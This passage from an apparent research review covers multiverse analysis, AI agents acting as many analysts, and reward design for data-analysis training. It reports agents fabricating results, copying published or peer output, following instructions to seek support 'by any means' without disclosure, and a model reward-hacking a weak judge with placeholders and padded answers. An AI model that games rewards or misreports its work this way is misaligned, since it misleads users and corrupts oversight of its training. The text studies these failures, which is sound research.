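| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | none given |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F, main evidence | 96 | 100% | 67% | none given |
| F, secondary evidence | 74 | 68% | 20% | not comparable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
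| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

Gao and Xiao write in their introduction that survival ranged from unanimous to zero, but the highest survival rate in their results is 78%. The results were unanimous only on the sign, in study A and in the main evidence of study F.

A low survival rate can mean different things. In study E, most specifications had the opposite sign to the published estimate, which came entirely from comparisons with units that had already adopted the policy. In study C, nearly all the estimates had the published sign and were typically a little larger than the original. They failed because the policy applied to whole areas, while the published analysis had grouped its observations at a finer level. When the agents calculated the standard error by area, the p-value of the original specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15.

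The rate also depends on sample size. If the sample gives each specification only an even chance of detecting a real effect, about half of them will miss it on average, even if every one is sound. The rate also weights all specifications equally, so ten near-copies of one analysis count ten times.

A high rate of support among specifications does not show that a conclusion is true, because they may all share a flaw. In study J, 91 of the 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the action that was supposed to cause it.

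The second model agreed with the first on the overall verdict for six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In study H, the first model's test left none of the 180 specifications significant, while the second model chose another recognised test and got a survival rate of 38%. The two models disagreed on study I because the second did not list a control that the first had included in every specification. A survival rate therefore depends on who lists and judges the forks, which matters if it is used as a reward.

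Gao and Xiao also asked a third model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge the options for four of the studies. The three models agreed on the one study where textbooks settle the decisive choice, and disagreed on the three where several tests were defensible. This fits the claim that, for some estimands, no shared standard ranks the methods. The test is small, and models trained on similar texts might agree on a mistake.

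The ten studies were not a random sample, so the rates do not show how robust published research is in general. Gao and Xiao also do not know how often their method raises a false alarm. They suggest testing it on findings known to be robust and on analyses with deliberate flaws.

### Responsibility and manufactured doubt

Multiverse analysis has critics as well as advocates. *IPMAN* (2026), which is about pruning multiverse charts, cites a July 2026 paper by Modrák with two objections in its title, *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*.

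The objection about responsibility is that an author can run hundreds of specifications instead of deciding which one answers the question. An analyst at the invented firm who submits all eight gaps without comment tells the employer less than one who reports 8,000 and explains why, despite doing more work. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, places the method somewhere between a solution and "but wait, what exactly do I do with this?" She notes that AI agents can already build a multiverse from a published article with little effort. The median cost for Gao and Xiao's ten studies was 56 dollars.

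When analyses are easy to run, it is also easier to manufacture doubt. Half of the eight specifications at the invented firm show women earning less. A lawyer for the firm could add two more measures of typical pay within grades, such as the most common salary and an average that ignores the extremes. Both would show no gap under either assumption about the missing men, so the share of specifications showing a gap would fall from a half to a third. A trade union could instead raise the share to two thirds by adding the same two measures to the comparison of all staff. Neither would need to make an arithmetic error or learn anything new about the firm.

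Something similar can happen without any intent to mislead. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), which studies the effect of showing alternative analysis paths, warns that there is no "correct" multiverse and that too many options, or poorly justified ones, can hide a meaningful effect. Auspurg's complaint about billions of regressions concerns the same risk. The three conditions of Simonsohn and his co-authors offer some protection because they rule out redundant specifications like the lawyer's extra ones. But somebody has to apply the conditions, and the second model's results show that careful judges can disagree about which specifications to include.

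People who run a multiverse on published work also have an advantage over the original authors. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a paper on computational social science, points out that the original authors had to work by trial and error, while their critics start with a finished analysis. The paper recommends using a multiverse to find out which choices matter, and asks authors to run one themselves, preferably as part of a preregistered plan. Gao and Xiao kept the ten studies anonymous, and think authors should be able to inspect and dispute an assessment before anyone publishes a version that names them.

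These are good reasons to demand an argument for each specification, but they do not justify going back to a single unexplained analysis. Five of Gao and Xiao's ten studies gave explicit assurances, such as that another choice made no difference, that did not hold up in their own data. Many of the choices that mattered most received little or no discussion. When authors identified an important choice and argued for it, the assessment often supported them. Study F, for instance, defended its way of modelling the treatment, and its main result held in every specification that used it.

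## AI agents as the many analysts

A many-analysts study takes a lot of human labour. In 2026 several research groups replaced the human teams with AI analysts, language-model agents that each carry out a whole analysis, from data to written conclusion. An agent costs a few dollars to run, and hundreds can work at once. Organisers can also run experiments on agents that they could not run on people, such as restarting the same analyst with no memory of its first attempt, or changing one paragraph of its instructions and comparing the conclusions.

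### The same model with the same prompt

Human analysts differ in training, habits and opinions, but two runs of one model with one prompt do not, so any disagreement between the runs must have another source. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested such runs on public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine twelve yearly files, identify people reappointed to the same position, calculate each department's annual reappointment rate, and estimate whether that rate was related to the number of appointments.

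Cui and Alexander used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with two prompt styles and four temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in total. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. At zero, the model should almost always pick the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce nearly the same analysis each time. Even at zero, some runs of the same prompt led to different conclusions.

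The estimates formed clusters, which suggests that the runs followed a few distinct paths. Most of the differences arose during data preparation, as they did for many of the economists in the DACA study. Runs differed in which files they included, how they read the years, and whether they kept records with no department name. When two records tied in a sort, their order determined which one counted as a person's first appointment. Most runs still found no significant relationship, as did the human analysis that Cui and Alexander used for comparison, but a few produced a test statistic large enough to support the opposite conclusion.

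The models in this study wrote their code without seeing its output, whereas an agent can inspect its results and correct its mistakes. Cui and Alexander also deliberately left some details of the task open, as a manager might when briefing a junior analyst. They studied one dataset, and they do not claim that the runs that differed from the human analysis were wrong.

### Agreement on the estimand is not enough

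In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu used agents that could run code, read the output and revise their work for up to an hour. They told every agent which quantity to estimate, so that agents would not disagree merely because they interpreted the question differently.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| The football records | Dark-skinned players are more likely to receive red cards | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
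| A randomised trial of AI coding tools by METR, which evaluates AI systems | AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer | Ratio of typical completion times with and without AI, comparing each developer's own tasks |
| American election surveys going back to 1948 | People who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely | Standardised coefficient relating news watching to the mismatch between views and ideology |

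The agents ran on four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, and completed 4,946 runs. They disagreed widely on all three datasets. For the election surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive even among runs that passed a check of their methods. The agents chose different numbers of covariates, different types of regression and standard errors, and different ways of pooling the survey years.

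However, the estimand was not completely fixed. An "adjusted" difference in red cards has a different meaning if the analyst adjusts for club as well as playing position, so some agents were still estimating different quantities. The coding trial is a cleaner test because it randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, so adjusting for covariates should mostly make the estimate more precise without changing its meaning. The agents also reached different conclusions about the trial, and their models differed in how they handled recorded times of zero and differences between developers.

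### What the auditor checked

In early trials, some agents wrote confident reports about results they had made up, and others repeated the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had an auditor agent review every run. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a critical reviewer for a leading journal.

The auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, so it could check whether the numbers in the report came from calculations the agent had done. It scored the work from 0 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including whether the analysis estimated the specified quantity, whether it accounted for the structure of the data (such as repeated observations of the same player), and whether the conclusion considered the size and uncertainty of the estimate as well as its p-value. It then gave an overall verdict, and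 3,303 runs (67%) passed.

A pass means that a language model judged the analysis sound, but the estimate could still be wrong. Nobody knows the right answer for the football or election data, so Bertran and colleagues could not measure how often the auditor was wrong. The auditor was Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected Sonnet 4.5's runs least often (18%, against 26% to 48% for the others). Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have favoured work that resembled its own.

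In fewer than 1% of runs, the agent misread the direction of its own result, for instance by reporting support for a hypothesis when the estimate had the opposite sign. The auditor did not reliably catch these errors. Bertran and colleagues fixed them with a short program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

### Steering by persona

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions, using five versions that they call personas. The auditor rejected far more runs when the instructions told the agent to look for support.

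| Persona | What the instructions said | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, but be open about the strength of the evidence | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but achieve it by any means and do not mention this in the report | 57% |

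The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strong confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 points for the coding trial. The pattern held for all four models. The difference was smaller, but still present, after excluding runs that failed the audit. Of the runs with the most extreme instructions, 43% passed the audit.

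Most of this shift came from telling agents to search for support, since the negative and positive personas gave fairly similar results. The confirmation-seeking prompt told agents to try many models, use one-sided tests and present the most favourable defensible result as the main one. A human research assistant given the same instructions would also find more support. The 66-point shift therefore mostly measures how well agents follow instructions, and is weak evidence of how a passing remark from a user would affect them.

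*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, by Meysam Alizadeh and colleagues, repeated this kind of test with newer models in June 2026. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) 20 times each on the immigration data. Agents assigned an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not shift. When the researchers told the agents to select findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while the estimates hardly changed.

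The estimates could stay the same because the instruction affected a later step. An analyst with estimates for six policies needs a rule for turning them into one verdict, such as "the hypothesis is supported if at least four are negative and significant". Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's runs reached favourable verdicts by leaving out such a rule rather than adopting a looser one, which a check of the estimates alone would not have revealed.

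Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou report a stronger effect of belief in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). They gave agents personas with opposing prior beliefs in political science, public health, psychology and biology, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. This is hard to reconcile with the small effects of belief in the other two experiments. According to Balaji and colleagues, Miao's agents received example specifications that varied along seven preset kinds of choice. Already having these alternatives may explain the stronger effect, but nobody has tested this.

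A user can get a biased result without a biased prompt by running a neutral agent many times and keeping the answer they like. If 20% of neutral runs support a hypothesis, a user who runs the agent ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one supportive report. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers who use AI analysts publish their prompts along with their code and data, and report the whole range of results.

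### 150 agents and one stock-market fund

The ten-study project in *When AI Analysts Disagree* grew out of a pilot in which Gao and Xiao copied the design of the human finance study. In March 2026 they ran 100 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The data were about seven billion rows containing every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks an index of 500 large American companies. Each agent worked in isolation, because agents in earlier trials had found and copied one another's output. The pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

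Each agent tested six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over the decade. For each hypothesis, the agent had to choose a measure and estimate its average percentage change per year. Unlike Bertran and colleagues, Gao and Xiao did not specify the estimand.

| Feature of the market | Median estimate (% a year) | Width of the middle half of estimates (points) | Most influential fork | Variance the fork explained |
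|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realised spread (what dealers keep after prices move) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
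| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Choice of measure | 62% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that counted dollars found that volume rose by about 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Both can be right, because when the price rises, fewer shares can trade for more money. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 points, so almost all of the disagreement came from the choice between dollars and shares.

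A fork can explain most of the variance and still matter little. The choice between logarithms and plain values accounted for 88% of the variance in estimates of the quoted spread, but nearly every agent found a fall of about 6% a year. For efficiency, no single fork explained much of the variance, but one technical choice could change the sign of the answer. Many agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows how well one price movement predicts the next and would be zero in a perfectly efficient market. If autocorrelation goes from −0.2 to −0.1, an agent that keeps the minus sign will record an increase, and one that drops it will record a decrease. In the pilot, the median estimate was +1.6% a year for agents that used absolute values and −0.6% for those that used signed ones.

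Each model's agents also strongly favored particular measures. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose the variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter intervals. The distributions of the two models' estimates differed significantly for all six hypotheses.

Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. All but one chose to count shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the middle half of the volume estimates spanned 1.7 points, down from 10.7. Someone who ran only the OpenAI agents would have concluded that analysts agree trading volume fell. The one agent that counted dollars found a rise of 5.8% a year, close to what the Claude agents that counted dollars found.

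All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, whereas 58% of the human finance teams had. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The narrower range is not necessarily a loss, since averaging percentage changes was a major source of noise in the human study. But the agents would not have revealed a disagreement that was common among people. Gao and Xiao also cite a working paper by Huang, Menkveld and Yu, who gave descriptions of the finance study's tasks to 158 separate instances of GPT. Those answers also concentrated on a narrow set of analysis paths.

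### Peer review and imitation

In the second stage of the pilot, two AI reviewers rated and criticized each report, and the agent then revised its work. In these revisions, 42% of the agents switched measures and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point, but their estimates did not converge. The spread changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis, and across all six hypotheses, 28% of the agents' estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

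In the third stage, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. Where agents settled on the same measure, the spread among those using it fell by 80% to 99%. The spread across all agents did not fall for every hypothesis, because some agents still used different measures.

Agents may have switched measures because the top reports persuaded them that a different measure was better. This is plausible for market efficiency, where 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio used in the top reports. But only Sonnet agents had started with autocorrelation, so this was largely Sonnet agents switching to the measure that the other model's agents tended to use.

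Persuasion explains the trading volume results much less well. Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, large numbers of agents should not have switched in both directions. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents agreed on whom to copy rather than on what was correct. This is a problem for any training method that treats agreement among models as a sign that an answer is right.

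Imitation may also explain some of the convergence among the human finance teams. Gao and Xiao used simple prompts and think a better-designed system might get agents to evaluate one another's reports more carefully.

### Choices that the write-up leaves out

A reader can question an analyst's choices only if the report mentions them. Balaji and colleagues compared code with write-ups for 204 of the football analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, and for 19 of the original human teams whose code was available. Their system, ForkSCOPE, uses language models to split each script into separate decisions and match each one to the sentences that describe it. It found 3,946 decisions at 317 forks.

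Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the write-up. Many others were hard to recover from the prose, and the system recovered about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the written reports alone. When a report did describe a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for AI analysts and 85% for people. The AI reports were somewhat more complete, but the agents had instructions to document every choice, and the comparison included only 19 human teams.

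These rates are rough because they depend on which model does the reading. When Balaji and colleagues replaced Opus with Sonnet for this step, the share of unreported decisions about doubled, and they do not know which figure is closer to the truth. The number of forks varied between 281 and 317 when they repeated the grouping step on identical input. The most common forks were stable, and most of the variation came from choices that few analysts faced.

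Of the analytic choices, the method of calculating standard errors was most strongly related to the verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis. But when Balaji and colleagues tested their predictions on analyses they had held out, the choices together explained only about 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in estimates. They did not assign the choices at random, so these relationships may not be causal.

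Papers by human authors also leave out choices that affect the results. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the Brady and Finnigan article that the immigration study was based on. With the original code, the agents matched essentially all of them. With only a description of the methods, they matched at most about 1% exactly, although they got the sign and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). The article did not explain, for example, that the value 999,996 in one survey's income data meant "no answer". Because agents handled such details differently, their samples differed by up to about 1,000 people.

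Details missing from a written method sometimes make little difference. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analyzed the football data, and let them depart from it where they thought they should. The agents had to fill in whatever the team had not written down, but their estimates clustered around the team's own.

### How AI disagreement compares with human disagreement

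The immigration data allow the most direct comparison between people and agents, because both tested the same hypothesis with the same surveys. Alizadeh and colleagues compared their agents with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random. The percentages below give each team or run equal weight, regardless of how many models it produced.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
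| Significant and negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant and positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Codex's results resemble the human teams' results. Claude Code ran about three times as many models as either but rarely found a significant positive effect, so running many models does not necessarily produce a wide range of results. For most of the individual policies, Alizadeh and colleagues could not distinguish the agents' estimates from the human teams', although with 20 teams they could easily have missed a modest difference. Both agents differed from the human teams when they combined the policies into one scale. The agents seem to have used a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams combined questions in more varied ways.

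In the market pilot, the middle half of the agents' estimates for market efficiency spanned 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for the human teams. But for four of the six hypotheses, the agents' spread was more than three times the typical agent's standard error, whereas in the human study the two were similar in size. The studies used different markets and different amounts of data, so neither comparison is strong evidence about whether agents disagree more than people do.

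Agents and people are more clearly alike in why they disagree. Both diverge over measures, data preparation and standard errors, and in two of the three AI experiments that varied prior beliefs, the beliefs alone had little effect on the conclusions. The agents' disagreement is often easier to trace. In their analyses of trading volume, one analytical choice explained 95% of the variance, whereas the recorded choices in the human immigration study left more than 95% unexplained. But each pilot agent submitted one estimate per hypothesis, which simplifies the calculation, and analytical choices explained much less of the variance in the football analyses.

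Some of the resemblance may exist because the models had access to the human results. The football study is famous, and some of the early agents repeated its findings. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents search the web freely, so an agent could have found the published immigration study. The METR trial was recent enough that the models are unlikely to have learned its results in training, and the agents' analyses of it still differed.

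A hundred runs of one model are also not equivalent to a hundred analysts. The runs differ by chance, but they all share that model's tendencies, as the OpenAI agents' near-unanimous choice of share volume shows. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two companies, and Gao and Xiao think a group drawn from several models may be more diverse than repeated runs of one. This would help where models tend to choose different methods, but not where they all omit the same one. In the pilot, mixing Sonnet and Opus produced two measures of market efficiency, but no agent calculated relative changes.

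## Rewarding agreement with one answer

A developer who wants a model to interpret data well could collect questions that analysts have already answered, and reward the model whenever its conclusion agrees with theirs. The case against doing so has four steps:

- The model earns more reward when its conclusion matches the reference answer.
- If the question leaves a fork open, the reference answer is only one of several defensible answers.
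- A model can often predict the reference answer from the wording of the question and from general knowledge, without analysing the data.
- Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, so if predicting the reference answer earns more than analysing the data, the model will learn to predict.

The reward depends on the match by design. The claim about forks is true of some questions and false of others. Researchers can test whether a model can predict the answer without the data. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents data-analysis questions but withheld the data files. Accuracy fell by only 40.5% on QRData, which tests statistical and causal reasoning, and by 44.4% on another set, DiscoveryBench. It fell by 86.8% on DAEval, a set of short queries about particular tables, presumably because a model can't guess a figure from a table it has never seen. Where the agents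 still answered correctly, they may have memorised the answer, guessed it from background knowledge, or picked up on patterns in the wording.

Nie and colleagues now run five leading models without the data and drop any question that at least three of them answer correctly. This removes questions whose reference answers are easy to guess. But a question can also pass the filter because its reference answer is an odd one that few analysts would reach, and rewarding a match with that answer would be no better than rewarding an easy guess.

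### What a guess earns

The pooled shares from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (74% of reanalyses supported the published claim, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite) show how much guessing could pay. Suppose a developer draws the reference answer for each claim at random from those shares, and a model analyses the data as the human analysts did, so that its conclusions follow the same shares. The two will match this often:

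(0.74 × 0.74) + (0.24 × 0.24) + (0.02 × 0.02) = 0.606, or 60.6%

A model that always answers "supported" without opening the data will match 74% of the time. It gets more reward without doing better analysis.

The same holds for any set of shares. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the reference answers and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are how often the model gives each answer, the match rate is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃. This is a weighted average of the p's, so it can't exceed the largest p, and the model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common answer.

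These figures only illustrate the point, because each study has its own distribution of conclusions. The same pooled shares could come from very different sets of claims:

| How conclusions might divide across 100 claims | Match rate of a model that follows each claim's shares | Match rate of a model that always answers "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts split 74/24/2 on every claim | 60.6% | 74% |
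| Analysts all support 50 claims and split 48/48/4 on the rest | 73.1% | 74% |
| Analysts agree on every claim: 74 supported, 24 no effect, 2 opposite | 100% | 74% |

If analysts agree with one another about each claim, a model earns more by analysing the data to find out which claims fail than by guessing. The real claims are between these extremes, since all the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. Rewarding agreement is therefore least harmful on questions with an undisputed answer and most harmful on the kind that many-analysts studies examine.

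The training procedure may also give disputed questions extra influence. In a common method, the model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Chao Chen, Fuqi Lin and colleagues (2026) discarded such questions and drew new ones when they trained a sports-data agent at Alibaba for *Sports Agent*.

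Suppose a model attempts the question about the invented payroll eight times. Five attempts report a gap of 8,000, three report no gap within grades, and the reference answer is 8,000. The average reward is 0.625, so the five attempts score above average and the other three score below it. Training will make the model more likely to report 8,000, although nothing in the payroll favours that reading. Training on a question that the model always answers correctly would have no effect. This is an inference from how the method works, and applies only where the model's attempts differ because of open forks rather than mistakes.

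### Published results as the reference

Published articles are a convenient source of reference answers because many come with data and a stated conclusion, but those conclusions are easy to predict. Every claim in the 2026 project came from a significant result, so a model that always answered "supported" would match all 100 published conclusions. A developer could prevent this by reversing the wording of half the claims. The model would then have to work out the direction of each published result, but it might do so by recalling the article or guessing what a journal would publish.

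A published result may also be one that few other analyses would give. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) examines 304 finance claims based on natural experiments. On average, 25% of the specifications supported the published claim, and for 71 claims none did. For 27% of the claims, the median specification had the opposite sign from the published estimate. If the published signs were the reference answers, a model would lose reward on those claims for reporting the sign of the median specification. The 25% counts every specification equally, so it is not comparable with the 74% from the social sciences, where each human analyst chose the analysis they thought best. The finance claims came from only 12 experiments, so they may not be typical of the field.

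*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo et al., 2026) shows how hard it would be to interpret a high score. Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed 180 published studies five times each, with access to both the article and the data. For 82 of them, human analysts' results from the 2026 project were available for comparison. The model reached the published conclusion in 95% of these 82 studies and the human analysts in 83%. The 83% is a share of studies, whereas the 74% is a share of individual reanalyses. The model's effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) but hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11).

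A reward for matching the published conclusion would therefore rank the model above the people. The model may have analysed the data better, but Holtdirk and colleagues warn that it may only have kept closer to the article. They found no sign that it had copied or memorised results, although they could not rule out that seeing the studies in training had helped it in subtler ways. Giving the model only the abstract made little difference to how often it recovered the original effect size. They think the claim and the structure of the dataset were enough to steer it towards one analysis, though an abstract usually also reveals what the study found.

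Training a model on published results would teach it to conclude what authors concluded and to reproduce their tendency to report larger effects than other analysts find in the same data.

### A majority of experts as the reference

If a question has a right answer, the majority view of several experts should be a better reference answer than the view of one expert or a single published article. If each of five analysts has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. With 25 analysts, this rises to 98%.

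The calculation fails if the experts make the same mistake. In the second stage of the DACA study, at most about a third of the economists applied the definition of eligibility exactly, so a reference answer based on their typical estimate would mostly reflect analyses that departed from the instructions. Most economists also once accepted comparisons with regions that had already adopted a policy, and a model rewarded for agreeing with a panel from that time would have learned to make them. A vote can also discard information the experts have. In the brain-imaging study, most teams answered no to three hypotheses that their combined maps supported.

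When a question has several defensible answers, the majority view is only the most popular of them. In the football study, 20 of the 29 teams found a significant effect, so a majority vote would make the reference answer yes, and the other nine teams would get no reward, including any that had analysed the data equally well. A majority vote also makes the reference answer easier to predict. In 80 of the 100 studies, more than half of the analysts supported the published claim, so a model that always answered "supported" would match the majority at least 80% of the time, compared with 74% if the developer drew one analyst's conclusion at random.

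A panel of AI analysts would be cheaper, but their agreement may mean less, since agents in the stock-market pilot seem to have copied the top-rated reports.

### A judge model

A judge model can score an answer with or without a reference answer. It can match answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently, and it can assess the code as well as the conclusion. But a model trained on these scores learns to produce whatever scores well, which may not be good analysis.

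Zijie Chen, Zhenghao Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested judge-based rewards on science questions with free-text answers, such as what the larva of a crustacean does in its life cycle. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and compared three ways of rewarding it:

- A judge compared the final answer with the reference and gave 1 or 0.
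- A judge checked the response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.
- A judge checked the rubric and also checked the final answer separately, with the final answer counting as much as four essential criteria.

They started each version from the same partly trained model and used 100,000 open-ended questions. They also trained one version on 100,000 questions whose answers a program could check, and another on a mix of both. The table gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and on the same questions rewritten without the options.

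| Reward | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Judge gives 1 or 0 | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Rubric only | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric and final-answer check | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Program checks the answer | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Program for checkable questions, rubric and answer check for the rest | 54.2 | 24.9 |

The 1-or-0 judge left the model worse than it started. In an early run, the model began submitting the placeholder from its instructions instead of an answer, and the judge accepted it. For the question about the larva, the judge wrote a good answer that the model had never given and marked that as correct. Before finishing one pass through the questions, the model was producing only placeholders.

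Zijie Chen's group then told the judge to check that each answer was complete and meaningful. The judge still failed an adequate answer that omitted minor details, and passed one that, by the researchers' count, gave only one of the four conditions in the reference. With the rubric alone, the model instead learned to write very long responses that collected points for many criteria without solving the problem.

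The judge had about four billion parameters, like the model in training, and a larger judge would probably detect a blank answer. The questions came from sources such as textbooks and websites and did not involve analysing a dataset. The experiment is good evidence that a model will exploit a weak judge, but it does not show how a strong judge would score competing interpretations of the same data. The rubrics have a similar limitation to a reference answer, because OpenAI's o3 wrote them and could have listed one defensible approach as essential.

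The sports-data agent's task is closer to data analysis. It answers questions by writing database queries and revising them after reading the results. Chao Chen's group used two kinds of reward. If a question has a reference query, a program runs the agent's query and the reference query and checks that they return the same result. Open-ended analyses have no single reference query, so a judge model, Qwen3.7-Max, reads the question, the agent's queries and their results. It assesses whether the agent covered what the user asked, used valid queries and worked efficiently, then decides whether the agent resolved the question. The judge does this three times, and the reward is the share of favourable decisions.

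This reward is harder to exploit than the one in the science experiment. The judge sees the results of the agent's queries, and an attempt reaches the judge only if the agent has used a tool and submitted its work properly. An agent also fails if it leaves out a condition the user asked for or substitutes an approximate measure. But the judge does not read the agent's final written response, so the reward covers how the agent gathered its evidence but not whether it interpreted that evidence correctly.

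Repeating the judgement makes the reward less noisy but does not remove a bias. If the judge approves a method 90% of the time, that method's average reward is 0.9 with one judgement or three. Chao Chen's group say they repeat the judgement to reduce variation between calls, not to form a majority vote.

The reinforcement learning raised the agent's accuracy from 96.7% to 97.8% on 200 routine sports questions and from 70.7% to 74.0% on 100 harder ones. It also raised its scores on four of five tests with general databases, with the largest gain (from 28.4% to 54.0%) on a test where the agent has to ask the user to clarify ambiguous requests. But the agent trained on both kinds of reward together, so it's unclear how much of these gains came from the judge.

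A judge may also favour the methods of its own model family, though this is an inference that no experiment described here tests directly. The Sonnet auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* was easiest on Sonnet's own analyses, perhaps because they were the best, and Sonnet and Opus agents favoured different measures in the stock-market pilot. If a judge treats its own usual method as the normal one, training with that judge would push other models towards it. In both training experiments, the judge and the trained model were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so a shared preference would be hard to notice because the model would already tend to use the methods the judge favoured.

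### When one reference answer is enough

Many questions have one right answer. For example, the average gap among all staff on the complete payroll is 8,000. The argument fails at its second step for these questions, and rewarding a model for matching the right answer is a sound way to train it. In the science experiment, checking answers with a program improved both scores, and combining this with the rubric and answer check worked better still.

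However, an answer that is easy to check may not be the only right one. A program can check whether an answer equals 8,000 even if the question never said whether to compare staff within grades. Zijie Chen's group classed a question as checkable if its reference answer was, for example, a number, a formula or a multiple-choice option. This tests the answer's form, so a developer would need a separate test of whether the question allows other answers.

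Some questions have many right answers but a clear criterion for judging them. One question in GPQA-Diamond asks which energy difference would let a physicist distinguish two quantum states, and any difference well above a certain size is correct. For the free-text version, the researchers used that condition as the reference answer instead of a single value. This works when experts agree on what makes an answer correct, as they do for the quantum states but not for whether a firm pays women less.

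Developers can also try to settle which answer is correct before using it as the reference. Reviewers who read the code can reject analyses that miscount veterans or misapply an eligibility rule, and lost records sometimes turn up. Such checks can show that one answer is right and the others wrong. Settling the question is harder when it requires a new study. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined the thirteen methods that SCORE used to judge replications. They found that at typical sample sizes these methods could not reliably determine whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. A developer who treated each replication as conclusive would often reward agreement with noise.

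Adjudication cannot choose between two estimands that answer different questions, but the developer can reword the training question to specify one estimand, or drop that question. Nie and colleagues remove ambiguous items from the question sets they adapt. This makes the reward more reliable, but the model gets no practice in deciding what an ambiguous question should mean, which is what the two analysts of the invented payroll disagreed about.

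## Checking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence

A developer who rewards agreement with one answer has to know which answer is right, but a checker can find many mistakes in an interpretation without knowing that. For example, an analyst of the invented payroll may reasonably compare staff within grades. If she then writes that women earn less than men in the same grade when her result shows no such gap, anyone who compares the sentence with the result can see the mistake.

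### Five parts of an interpretation

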